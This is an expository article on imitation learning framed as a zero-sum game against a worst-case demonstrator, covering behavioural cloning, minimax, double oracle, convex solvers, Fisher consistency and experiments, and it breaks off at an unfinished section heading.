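# Predicting and imitating a demonstrator as a game against an adversary

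## Imitation, prediction and zero-sum games: the basic ideas

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a record of a person or another machine acting. The program is the *learner*, and the person or machine it learns from is the *demonstrator*. Many papers write "expert" for demonstrator, although much of the theory applies equally to a demonstrator that performs poorly. Engineers use imitation when a task is easier to show than to specify, and driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of the things a driver trades off, such as following distance, speed, pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not state how much weight to give each one.

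Any record covers far fewer situations than can come up later, so the learner has to assume something about the decisions nobody recorded. Statistical methods usually assume that these resemble the recorded ones. The adversarial approach instead assumes the worst. It lets an *adversary*, a player who wants the learner to do badly, choose whatever the record doesn't settle, and looks for the prediction or policy that has the smallest loss against that player.

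### One driver, and the terms for describing her

One of Abbeel and Ng drove in a highway simulator for two minutes while a computer recorded the steering ten times a second, giving 1,200 samples.

The usual model for such a sequence is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states (here, the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane), actions (steer to one of three lanes, or off the road to the left or right), and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of decisions in one run. In this record, $T = 1{,}200$.

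A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. If the driver comes up behind a slow car in the right lane and moves to the middle nine times in ten, her policy puts probability 0.9 on "middle lane" in that state. Real people don't fit this definition exactly, because they do not act on the present state alone. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, looked at people steering a robot arm to open a drawer. At the handle, the person pauses for several steps while the scene hardly changes. A policy based only on the current image cannot track how long the pause has lasted, so at every step it gives some probability to waiting and some to moving. For this reason, theorists often let the policy depend on the whole history.

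Nobody can read a full policy off two minutes of driving. Averages are easier. Choose some measurable properties of states and actions, collect them in a vector $\phi$, and add them up over a run. The expected totals are the *feature expectations*:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

(Abbeel and Ng use only states and give later steps less weight, but neither difference is important here.) When their driver drove "nicely", the published lane shares correspond to 718 samples in the right lane, 244 in the middle, 159 in the left and 79 off the road to the right, with no collisions. When the same person tried to hit other cars, 140 samples were collisions. These totals do not determine the order of the lane changes or what prompted them. Two drivers with quite different habits can therefore have identical feature expectations, which leaves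 the adversary free to choose between their behaviours.

The last term is *loss*, a number for how badly the learner did. It might be 1 for every wrong action and 0 otherwise, or the squared difference between the learner's steering angle and the driver's. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened. It is about 0.1 if the learner gave the driver's action probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The choice of loss matters. Suppose a tree stands in the road, and the driver swerves ten degrees left half the time and ten degrees right the other half. The single angle with the smallest expected squared loss is zero, which would steer the car into the tree.

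### Predicting her, imitating her, explaining her

A learner could use the driver's record in three ways. It could predict what she will do next, as software in a neighbouring car would have to. It could imitate her by driving the car itself. Or it could try to work out why she drives as she does, usually by looking for a *reward function*, a way of scoring states and actions that would tend to give her driving a high score. This last task is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

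When the learner and demonstrator have the same vehicle, imitation is almost the same as prediction, because the learner can predict what the demonstrator would do and then do it. With different vehicles, this is not enough. If the learner drives a loaded lorry, the demonstrator's steering angles will take it along a different path from hers, and it has to decide which differences matter. Chen, Monfort and colleagues treat imitation across different bodies as a distinct problem in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*. Their learner estimates how the demonstrator would behave in a new situation and separately chooses its own policy to keep the loss small, given what its own body can do.

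Explaining a driver's behaviour by inferring her reward is hard because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every way of driving optimal, including hers. Researchers still try to infer rewards because a reward can carry over to roads the driver never saw, where a list of her past actions may not help. Abbeel and Ng found a way around part of the difficulty for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. A learner that matches the driver's feature expectations then earns nearly the same total reward as she does, whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to identify the true reward.

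### Behavioural cloning, and how small errors grow

*Behavioural cloning* is the most direct method. It treats each recorded situation as a question and the driver's action as the answer, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning. In the usual version the learner picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

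which statisticians call maximum likelihood, and which is the same thing as making the total log loss on the record as small as possible. The textbook justification assumes that the test decisions come from the same source as the recorded ones. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, objected that this is false once the learner drives, because its own actions help decide which situations it meets next.

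The problem appeared early on real roads with ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training it on about five minutes of a person driving at roughly 4 miles an hour, after which it could drive at up to 20. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contained no examples of getting back there. Pomerleau's remedy was to shift and rotate every image in software, making 14 extra views in which the van seemed to be out of position, and to compute a corrected steering direction for each. This worked well, but the corrections came from a simple steering model because the driver had never demonstrated them. The model was based on the assumption that a driver out of position would head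 back to the same point ahead.

Without such a patch, errors compound. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the driver would meet. One error can take the car somewhere she never went, where the record doesn't show what to do, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. An error could begin at any of $T$ steps and spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow like $T^2\varepsilon$ rather than $T\varepsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives this as the standard bound.

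On the two-minute drive, a learner with an error rate of one per 10,000 decisions would make 0.12 mistakes per run on average if it always recovered at once, and about 70 if it never recovered. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a toy problem called Cliff, in which a learner that takes one wrong action stays at the bottom for the rest of the run.

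How much errors compound depends on the task and the method. Many mistakes are easy to recover from, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that quadratic growth is not inevitable for cloning with log loss. Compounding errors are still a problem in practice. On 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, Lazzati and colleagues measured a success rate of 69 per cent for policies that choose one action at a time from the current image, and 89 per cent for policies that commit to several actions at once. They attribute part of that gap to compounding errors, and the pauses described above account for another part. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, cautions that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success when the policy is in control.

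One remedy is to let the learner act and ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation it reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger, does this, but it requires a demonstrator who is still available to answer. If only a record of her behavior remains, the learner has to make assumptions about the situations the record doesn't cover.

### Matching pennies

In a *zero-sum game* one player's gain is the other's loss. A simple example is matching pennies, in which two players, Even and Odd, each secretly choose a side of a coin and then reveal their choices together. Even wins a penny from Odd if the sides match and loses a penny to Odd if they differ.

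Always showing heads is a *pure strategy*, and a poor one, because an Odd who expects it will always show tails. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among pure strategies. If Even shows heads with probability $p$, Even's expected winnings are $2p-1$ when Odd shows heads and $1-2p$ when Odd shows tails. An Odd who knows $p$ will choose whichever is smaller, leaving Even with $-|2p-1|$. Even's best choice is therefore $p = 1/2$, which guarantees an average of zero whatever Odd does. By the same calculation, Odd can hold Even to an average of zero by tossing a fair coin.

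So the most that Even can guarantee equals the least to which Odd can hold Even. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* establishes this for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies:

$$\max_{p}\min_{q} U(p,q) = \min_{q}\max_{p} U(p,q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the players' mixed strategies and $U$ is the expected payoff to the first player. The common number is the *game value*. Randomising is essential here. With pure strategies only, whoever moves second in matching pennies always wins, and the two sides of the equation are $-1$ and $+1$. With mixed strategies a player can announce the strategy beforehand (though not the result of the coin toss) and lose nothing by it. That is convenient for a learner, which has to settle on a policy before it finds out what it is up against.

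A *best response* is the strategy that does best against one given strategy of the other player. Against an Odd who shows heads six times in ten, Even's best response is heads every time. If each player always answers the other's last move this way, they never settle. Even switches to heads, Odd to tails, Even to tails, Odd to heads, and the cycle repeats. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on a website about AI alignment, describes the same problem for a program that imitates and a second program that tries to detect the imitation. If the second trains only against the imitator's current strategy, the two can cycle indefinitely, with the second losing every time.

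Suppose the driver comes to a fork and the learner predicts whether she will turn left or right, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. If the learner has no information about her and must minimize its worst-case expected loss, this is matching pennies with the payoffs relabelled. The learner should choose by tossing a fair coin, and the value of the game is an expected loss of one half.

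### Three different adversaries

Papers in this area use the word "adversary" for players with little in common.

One adversary is an imagined demonstrator, as bad for the learner as the data permit. Suppose the record shows that a driver turned left on four trips out of five, and the learner trusts that frequency. The adversary may now choose only among policies that turn left four times in five. The *constraint set* is the set of policies that agree with the measured properties. The learner predicts left, and its worst expected loss falls from one half to one fifth. Now suppose half the trips are in the rain and the record does not show which. All the driver's right turns might be on rainy trips, so on a wet day the learner must allow for an error rate of two in five. Chen and colleagues play this game over whole sequences of decisions. They say that the true demonstrator is "unlikely to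 be maximally detrimental to the learner". The assumption is meant to keep the learner from filling gaps in the record with optimistic guesses.

The idea is older than imitation learning. Statisticians have long studied games between a decision maker and "Nature", as in Grünwald and Dawid (2004), *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, without assuming that Nature is actually hostile.

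Another adversary is an imagined judge, who chooses the standard or the conditions of the test but does not change the demonstrator's behaviour. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire let the judge choose the reward function. If the learner keeps a better distance from other cars than the driver did but runs closer to the kerb, the judge will put all the weight on the kerb. A learner that still matches or beats the driver would do so under any weighting the judge could choose, including the true one if the features are adequate. In Swamy and colleagues' version, the judge is a *discriminator*, which looks for the measurement that best separates the learner's runs from the demonstrator's. The judge can also choose the test environment. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets this environment differ arbitrarily from the recorded one, as if the demonstration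 took place in summer and the test on ice, and allows the learner to stop partway through a run.

The worst-case demonstrator and the judge are precautions. Planning against a hostile version of the driver doesn't imply that she is hostile, just as designing a bridge for the worst storm on record doesn't imply that such a storm is coming.

Now suppose the driver is a real opponent in a race, and the learner, in the car behind, is trying to guess which side she will defend. She has a reason to be unpredictable, and if she can tell what the learner expects, she will do something else. She might even take the wrong line in practice on purpose to leave a misleading record. Chen and colleagues' set-up rules all of this out because it assumes that neither party's actions affect the other's. The constraint set may offer the learner no protection against her, because she need not keep driving as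 she did while the computer was recording. But she wants to win the race, which is not quite the same as wanting the learner's predictions to fail, so a learner that treats her as purely hostile may defend itself against moves that would also lose her the race.

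## Playing against the worst demonstrator the data allow

In 2016, Chen and colleagues turned the idea of a worst-case demonstrator into an algorithm. One of their test problems was making a camera follow basketball games as a human operator would.

### The rules of the game

Each player chooses a policy. The learner will act on its own policy, $\hat\pi$. The adversary's policy, $\check\pi$, is a proposal for how the demonstrator behaves, and the adversary may propose anything whose feature expectations match the record. With $\Xi$ for the constraint set, the game is

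$$\min_{\hat\pi}\;\max_{\check\pi\in\Xi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{loss}(\hat S_t,\check S_t)\right],$$

where $\hat S_t$ is the learner's state at step $t$ and $\check S_t$ is the state of the proposed demonstrator. The loss compares the two states at every step and adds up the results. It could be the distance between two cars, or 1 whenever they are in different lanes. A designer who also cares about actions can count the latest action as part of the state.

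Earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods each had a built-in loss, so a designer who wanted a different loss had to change the method. In this game, the designer chooses the features and the loss separately. The features determine which demonstrators could explain the record. The loss then determines which of those demonstrators would hurt the learner most, and therefore how the learner should act.

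This is also why the learner can have a different body. The proposed demonstrator moves according to the transition probabilities of the demonstrator's body, and the learner moves according to its own. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns from a slower robot that can walk over barriers. If the faster robot copied the slower one's moves, it would get stuck at the first barrier. In the game, it considers only routes it can take and picks the one that stays closest to the demonstrator in the worst case. The designer still has to choose the loss that defines "closest". A loss that compares positions at every step might make the faster robot hold back to avoid getting ahead, while a loss that compares only final positions would not penalize any route that ends in the right place.

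### An example with three positions

Suppose the demonstrator makes one decision, with actions at positions 0, 1 and 2, and we know from the record only that her mean position is 1. She might always choose the middle, or she might toss a fair coin between the two ends. Any policy with a mean of 1 gives the ends equal probability, so each policy in the constraint set is determined by $m$, the probability of the middle, and gives each end probability $(1-m)/2$.

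Take zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. If the learner picks the middle with probability $p$, its expected loss is

$$1-pm-\frac{(1-p)(1-m)}{2}.$$

When $p$ is above 1/3, the adversary does best by never choosing the middle, and the loss is $(1+p)/2$. When $p$ is below 1/3, the adversary does best by always choosing the middle, and the loss is $1-p$. Both losses are larger than 2/3. At $p=1/3$ the terms in $m$ cancel, and the loss is 2/3 whatever the adversary does. So the learner assigns probability 1/3 to the middle, and the game value is 2/3.

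The answer is quite different with squared loss. Because the demonstrator's mean is 1, the expected loss is the learner's mean squared distance from 1 plus the demonstrator's variance. The learner makes the first term zero by always picking the middle. The adversary maximizes the variance by never picking the middle, which makes both the variance and the game value 1.

The learner's best policy here is to take an action that the worst demonstrator never takes. A method that fits one policy to the record and copies it could not produce these two different policies. Whether the learner's action is sensible depends on the loss. If there is a tree in the road at the middle position, squared loss is a bad choice, and using it in a game doesn't correct that.

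In both versions the learner would have done just as well with no record, because a mean of 1 does not rule out the adversary's best strategy. The game values are also 2/3 and 1 when the adversary is free to choose anything. If the record also shows that the demonstrator chose the middle 80 per cent of the time, only one policy agrees with both facts, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The learner then always picks the middle, and its zero-one loss of 0.2 is due entirely to the demonstrator's own randomness, which no predictor could remove.

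Suppose again that only the mean is known, but the learner now has a different body from the demonstrator and cannot reach the middle. The constraint set stays the same because the demonstrator can still go there. Under squared loss, the game value rises from 1 to 2. Under zero-one loss, the adversary now always chooses the middle, so the learner is wrong every time. The learner's body therefore affects which demonstrator is worst without changing the set of possible demonstrators.

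### Turning the constraint into a reward

The constraint makes the game awkward to solve because it applies to the adversary's totals over a whole run, so the adversary cannot plan one step at a time without tracking those totals. Chen and colleagues remove the constraint with *Lagrange multipliers*, a standard method that replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it.

Let the adversary choose any policy, but pay it $w$ for each unit by which its feature total exceeds the total $\tilde c$ in the record, and let the learner set $w$. If the adversary's total is too high, the learner can make $w$ hugely negative. If it is too low, the learner can make $w$ hugely positive. Either way the adversary's payoff drops without limit, so it has to match the record after all. With one price per feature, the game becomes

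$$\min_{w}\,\min_{\hat\pi}\,\max_{\check\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{loss}(\hat S_t,\check S_t)+w\cdot\phi(\check S_t)\right]-w\cdot\tilde c.$$

For fixed multipliers $w$, the adversary receives the learner's expected loss in each state plus a weighted sum of the features. This sum has the same form as the reward functions that Abbeel and Ng assumed, so the multipliers act as reward weights.

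The weight in the three-position example is zero because requiring a mean of 1 doesn't reduce the loss the adversary can cause. If the mean is 1.2 instead, still with zero-one loss, the weight is 1/3 per unit of position, and the learner picks the middle with probability 1/3 and position 2 with probability 2/3. The adversary's expected loss and reward are then 1 and 0 at position 0, 2/3 and 1/3 in the middle, and 1/3 and 2/3 at position 2. They add up to 1 at every position, so the adversary is willing to mix the three positions in the proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which have a mean of 1.2. Subtracting $w\tilde c = 0.4$ from that total gives a game value of 0.6.

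To find the weights, the program starts with all of them at zero, solves the game, and compares the adversary's feature totals with the record's. It raises the weight of any feature whose total is too low, lowers the weight of any whose total is too high, and solves the game again. In the example, the adversary's mean position is 1 for every weight between zero and 1/3, so the weight keeps rising. Just above 1/3, the mean jumps to 1.5 and the weight comes back down. With shrinking steps, it settles at 1/3. The problem is convex in $w$, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

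The final weights can't be read as the demonstrator's real reward, because they also depend on the loss. Repeating the calculation with squared loss and the same mean of 1.2 gives a weight of zero, even though the demonstrator and the record haven't changed. Explaining and imitating are therefore separate in the constraint set, but the weights depend on both.

### The double oracle method

For fixed weights, the problem is an ordinary zero-sum game, but its payoff matrix is too large to write down. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every state at every step. On a 9 by 9 grid with four possible moves and 16 steps, there are $4^{1296}$ such policies, or about $10^{780}$, and the matrix would need that many rows and columns.

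Chen and colleagues used a method from *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). In that paper, McMahan, Gordon and Blum planned routes for a robot playing laser tag in a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, against an opponent who hides a sensor in one of four places, facing one of eight directions. The opponent's best mixed strategy put 99 per cent of the probability on four of these 32 placements. If good strategies use so few of the available options, a program might find those few without listing the rest.

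The *double oracle* method is named for its two *oracles*, subroutines that each return a best response for one player. The method keeps a short list of policies for each player and solves the small game between the lists. It then uses each oracle to find the best response, among all policies, to the other player's current strategy. If a best response improves on the small game's value for that player, the method adds it to the player's list and repeats; otherwise it stops.

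In the three-position game with zero-one loss and a mean of 1, it could go like this:

1. Both lists contain only the middle. The learner always matches the demonstrator, so the small game has value 0.
2. The adversary's best response is position 0, which raises the loss to 1. The program adds it. The learner's best response to that is also position 0, which goes on the learner's list.
3. Both lists now contain positions 0 and 1. The small game is matching pennies, with an expected loss of one half. The adversary's oracle returns position 2, which the learner never picks, and then the learner's oracle returns position 2 as well.
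4. With all three positions on both lists, each player picks each position a third of the time. The value is 2/3, and neither oracle can find an improvement.

The last check also covers policies outside the lists, so a solution of the small game that passes it also solves the whole game. With only three actions, the lists end up containing all of them, and the method saves no computation. It does save computation in larger problems, where finding each best response is a routine planning task. To find the adversary's best response, for example, the program holds the learner's policy fixed, treats the expected loss plus $w\cdot\phi$ as a reward in each state, and works backwards from the final step.

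It is hard to predict how many rounds this takes. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that tens or hundreds are usually enough, even in games far too big to enumerate. But they constructed games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially. In one of these, both players name a number and the larger one wins, with a double prize for winning by exactly one. The best response is never more than one above the largest number so far, so the lists climb one number at a time. If the players spell out their numbers in 20 binary digits, the method needs on the order of a million rounds. Zhang and Sandholm didn't study imitation games, so their result shows only that double oracle isn't guaranteed to finish quickly in general.

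### Counting visits instead of listing policies

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) removes the exponential worst case by describing each player's policy by how often the player is in each state and takes each action at each step. These frequencies, $p_t(s,a)$ for the learner and $q_t(s,a)$ for the adversary, are enough to compute the expected loss because the loss is a sum over steps and the two players move independently. On the 9 by 9 grid with 16 steps, each player needs 81 × 4 × 16 = 5,184 numbers instead of a probability for each of $10^{780}$ policies.

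Not every table of numbers describes a possible policy, because a player can only leave a state as often as it arrives there. The frequencies must satisfy

$$\sum_{s,a} q_t(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a} q_{t+1}(s',a)$$

for every state $s'$ and every step, and the same holds for $p_t$. These conditions are linear, and so are the feature totals. The expected loss is linear in each player's frequencies when the other's are fixed. Together this makes the game a convex optimisation problem of manageable size. Dividing $p_t(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives back the probability of each action there, so the program can turn the solution into a policy.

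Bashiri and colleagues also add a small penalty on large weights. It lets them solve for $w$ by hand and drop it, which leaves

$$\max_{q}\;\left[\min_{p}\sum_{t} p_t^{\top}L\,q_t\;-\;\frac{1}{2\lambda}\left\|\tilde c-\sum_t\Phi q_t\right\|^2\right],$$

where $L$ is the table of losses, $\Phi$ the table of features, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The adversary no longer has to match the record exactly, but it pays for the squared mismatch. Their program finds the learner's best response to the current $q$ by linear programming, moves $q$ a little in the direction that raises the objective, adjusts it to the nearest frequencies that a real policy could produce, and repeats.

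They timed this against double oracle on grid navigation, averaging over eight repetitions:

| Problem size | Convex method, seconds | Double oracle, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.6 | 30.1 |
| 432 | 1.8 | 42.1 |
| 1,024 | 6.0 | 141.1 |
| 2,000 | 98.6 | 608.1 |
| 3,500 | 496 | 2,020 |
| 5,500 | 881 | 4,970 |

Both methods reached nearly the same cost at every size, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The convex method was always faster, by about 19 times at the smallest size but less than six times at the largest. Between those two sizes, double oracle's time grew about 165-fold and the convex method's about 550-fold. The exponential growth that motivated the new method did not appear in this range. McMahan and colleagues found the opposite ranking in 2003, when their oracle methods were at least ten times faster than a linear program written directly in terms of frequencies. The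 polynomial size is a valuable guarantee, but which method is faster in practice seems to depend on the problem and the solver.

### Fisher consistency

A learner with unlimited demonstrations and features detailed enough to describe any policy should find the policy with the smallest loss. A method that does so is *Fisher consistent*. This property doesn't describe how well a method performs with few demonstrations, but a method without it can still go wrong when data are plentiful.

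Chen and colleagues proved that their game is Fisher consistent for every loss that adds up over states. The proof is short. If the features are rich enough, the constraint set contains only the demonstrator's true policy, so the adversary has no choice and the learner minimises its loss against that policy. This happened in the three-position example when the record included the frequency of the middle. The theorem is less useful for a learner with a handful of features, whose constraint set will usually contain many policies. For that case they give a separate guarantee that bounds the learner's loss as long as the true policy is in the set.

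The main competing method in their experiments, maximum margin planning, lacks this property. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced it in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) because they wanted outdoor robots to plan routes as a person would, without engineers having to tune the cost of grass, slopes and trees by hand. From one example path along a road, their program learned costs that kept the robot on roads in a different part of the map. From another path that stayed out of sight, it learned to plan hidden routes.

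The method looks for reward weights that score the demonstrated path above every alternative by a margin that grows with the loss, a measure of how much the alternative differs from the demonstration. A path that strays by one cell should score slightly worse than the demonstrated path, while one through the wrong valley should score much worse. In each round, the program finds the alternative that most violates this requirement by planning with the current reward plus the loss. It then shifts the weights away from that path's features and towards those of the demonstrated path. If no weights fully meet the requirement, the program minimises the total violation.

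This works well if the demonstrator nearly always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose instead that she takes route A 40 per cent of the time, and routes B and C 30 per cent each. Under zero-one loss the best prediction is A. Start with equal scores and raise A's score by a small amount $a$. The violation falls by $a$ in the 40 per cent of demonstrations that took A, and rises by $a$ in the other 60 per cent, because A is now a stronger competitor to the route she took. The average violation therefore rises by $0.2a$. Raising B's or C's score increases it more, so the method leaves all three scores tied, and more data will not break the tie. If she took A 60 per cent of the time, raising A's score would lower the average violation, and the method would predict A.

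Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, examined the problem for the support vector machine, a classifier built on the same margin principle. According to *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2020), Liu found that the usual extension to several classes is consistent under zero-one loss only if one answer has a probability above 1/2 in every situation. Whole routes rarely meet that condition. A driver who makes ten independent choices, each the same way nine times in ten, takes her most common route with a probability of only 0.35.

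Nowak-Vila and his co-workers also make it easy to see what the adversarial game changes. Let $v_y$ be the score of answer $y$, and let $q$ be a probability distribution over answers. For an observed answer $y$, the two objectives are

$$\max_q\left[\mathrm{loss}(y,q)+v\cdot q\right]-v_y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_q\min_z\left[\mathrm{loss}(z,q)+v\cdot q\right]-v_y.$$

The margin objective (left) measures the loss of the alternative against the recorded answer, while the game (right) measures it against $z$, the learner's best reply to the alternative. This one change makes the method consistent for any loss.

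Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) proved in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that margin methods are nevertheless consistent when the loss is a distance measured along a tree, such as the absolute difference between points on a line. They also found that margin methods can be consistent only if the loss is a distance and, for any three answers, some point lies on a shortest route between each pair. Straight-line distance on a grid fails this condition, because no point lies on all three sides of a triangle. Squared error fails because it is not a distance. Chen and colleagues used straight-line distance in their grid experiments and squared error for their camera, so maximum margin planning was at a theoretical disadvantage in both.

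### The experiments

In the grid experiments, a simulated robot crossed a 9 by 9 grid to a target. Each cell had a cost based on seven features plus random noise, and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7. The demonstrator followed the best policy for those costs. Chen and colleagues generated 200 runs, trained on 100 and tested on the rest. They measured the distance between learner and demonstrator at each step.

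The adversarial learner stayed closer to the demonstrator than maximum margin planning did. This held for grids from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15, and as the reliability of the moves, the noise in the costs and the number of runs varied. It also held when the learner and the demonstrator could not move in the same way. In one version, the demonstrator moved perfectly while the learner slipped with a probability of up to one half. In another, between 20 and 60 obstacles blocked only the learner. All of these tests compared the adversarial learner only with maximum margin planning, not with maximum entropy methods or behavioural cloning.

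The camera experiment used recordings by a human operator at high-school basketball games. Half of the 46 sequences were for training and half for testing. Each averaged 376 frames at 60 frames a second, so the test set was about two and a half minutes of film. The learner chose the camera's horizontal angle using 14 numbers that described where the players were. Chen and colleagues rounded the angle to 61 levels and the turning speed to five, which makes 305 states.

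They compared the game with three kinds of linear regression and with maximum margin planning. The predictions of two of the regressions jumped about as the players moved. The third regression, which also used the previous camera position, began well and then drifted away from the operator's path, much as errors compound in behavioural cloning. The adversarial learner was smoother and had lower squared and absolute errors. Maximum margin planning's errors were too large to fit on the chart. These results are good evidence that planning a whole sequence is better than a linear fit to each frame, but weaker evidence for assuming a worst-case demonstrator, because no other method that plans whole sequences came close enough to be a useful comparison.

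To test how much the choice of loss matters, Bashiri and colleagues trained a learner on a grid with four different losses, using between 2 and 64 demonstrations, and counted how often it chose the wrong action. The loss based on distance led to fewer wrong actions than the two losses that penalise mismatches directly and a random one. This is a little surprising, since a learner might be expected to do best when trained on the measure used to judge it. With so few demonstrations, the distance probably helps because it adds information about which cells are near each other.

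Their largest test was a simulated three-lane highway, 64 car lengths long, where the learner could drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic. They compared the game with maximum margin planning, its later relative LEARCH, and Abbeel and Ng's method, on the original road and on four new ones. The game did very well on both reward and the share of correct actions. Maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's method got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. This fits the theory, because more data from a noisy demonstrator make it clearer that no reward explains all of her behaviour.

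This result calls for caution, partly because Bashiri and colleagues sampled the demonstrations from a maximum-entropy policy rather than collecting them from people. Such a policy takes better-scoring actions more often but is otherwise as random as possible. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes this kind of demonstrator, and the game reduces to that method under log loss, yet they did not include it in the comparison. They also trained the game with a random loss but did not test the policy it produced. For a fair comparison with methods that don't randomise, they treated the learned weights $w$ as a reward and tested the best policy for that reward. The highway test therefore shows that the weights were useful, but it doesn't test the policy that protects the learner against the worst demonstrator.

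All of these problems are small enough for a computer to list every state, and both methods require known transition probabilities. Bashiri and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to discrete, low-dimensional problems, and they leave large problems that need neural networks to future work.

### What came afterwards

The consistency argument also appears outside imitation. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi developed the same max-min objective for predicting sequences and rankings, starting from the support vector machine and crediting the earlier work on adversarial games. They added a bound on the error after $n$ examples, which the earlier papers lacked. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

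Feature expectations depend on which situations the record contains, so they mislead the learner if, for instance, an instructor demonstrates mostly the difficult parts. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a more direct successor, instead admits every policy that takes the recorded action in each recorded state, however often that state appears. The adversary picks the worst such demonstrator along with a reward function, and the learner tries to keep its shortfall in reward small. This game reduces to a linear program. On a 40 by 40 grid, when the recorded states came from random wandering, *ROIL* performed well, while more data did not reliably help methods that match frequencies. When the states came from the demonstrator's own runs, a frequency-matching method also did very well.

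Ignoring the frequencies can discard useful evidence, as Doko and colleagues show with a small example. From the starting state, one action leads to a good place and the other to a bad place, and every recorded decision was made in the good place. A person would guess that the demonstrator goes there on purpose. But the data include no decisions from the starting state, so basic ROIL chooses between the two actions with equal probability. They found the method quite conservative when data were scarce, and it improved when they ruled out rewards under which the demonstrator would have been performing badly. Eight years after Chen and colleagues' paper, these tests still used problems whose states could all be listed.

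Most methods for large neural networks made the adversary a judge rather than a demonstrator. In Swamy and colleagues' version, the game's value is zero if the learner can copy the demonstrator exactly. Against a worst-case demonstrator, the value is usually above zero because the learner doesn't know whom to copy.

Work on learning across different bodies has moved towards video. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) learns a reward from videos of demonstrators with very different shapes and ways of moving, so a shared set of states doesn't have to be specified by hand. The term "distributionally robust" has also widened to cover changes in how the environment responds to actions, as in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) and *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026). *Distributionally Robust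 and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds safety constraints and applies the idea to a drone that has to avoid unsafe areas.

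## The generalisation guarantee and its conditions

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for learners with only a few features. If the demonstrator's true policy lies in the constraint set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then the learner's true expected loss exceeds the game value with probability at most $\alpha$. The game value is therefore an upper bound on that loss with probability at least $1-\alpha$, even though the learner has only partly observed the demonstrator.

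### The proof

Write $L(\hat\pi,\pi)$ for the expected loss of the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ against the true policy $\pi$, and $V$ for the game value. If $\pi$ is in the constraint set $\Xi$, then

$$L(\hat\pi,\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\check\pi\in\Xi}L(\hat\pi,\check\pi)\;=\;V,$$

because the true policy is one of the candidates for the maximum. So the loss can exceed $V$ only if the true policy is outside the set, and that has probability at most $\alpha$. (The paper prints the conclusion for a loss that equals or exceeds $V$, but the proof supports it only for a loss that exceeds $V$. If the set contains nothing but the true policy, the two are always equal.)

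The probability is over the draw of the demonstrations. Before anyone collects them, there is, say, a 95 per cent chance that they will produce a valid certificate, but after that the certificate is either valid or not.

Any policy, including one from behavioural cloning, has a valid certificate, because the proof does not require $\hat\pi$ to be the learner's best strategy. The certificate is the policy's loss against the worst demonstrator in the set, and solving the game finds the policy whose certificate is lowest. If the solver stops early, the learner can still certify its current policy by computing the adversary's best response to it.

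Compounding errors don't weaken the bound, because the game value is an expected loss over the learner's own runs. The bound holds even when the learner reaches situations that the demonstrator never visited. However, the learner must know the transition probabilities for both its own body and the demonstrator's.

The theorem assumes a constraint set that contains the true policy with a known probability, but it does not show how to build one.

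### Why the constraints need slack

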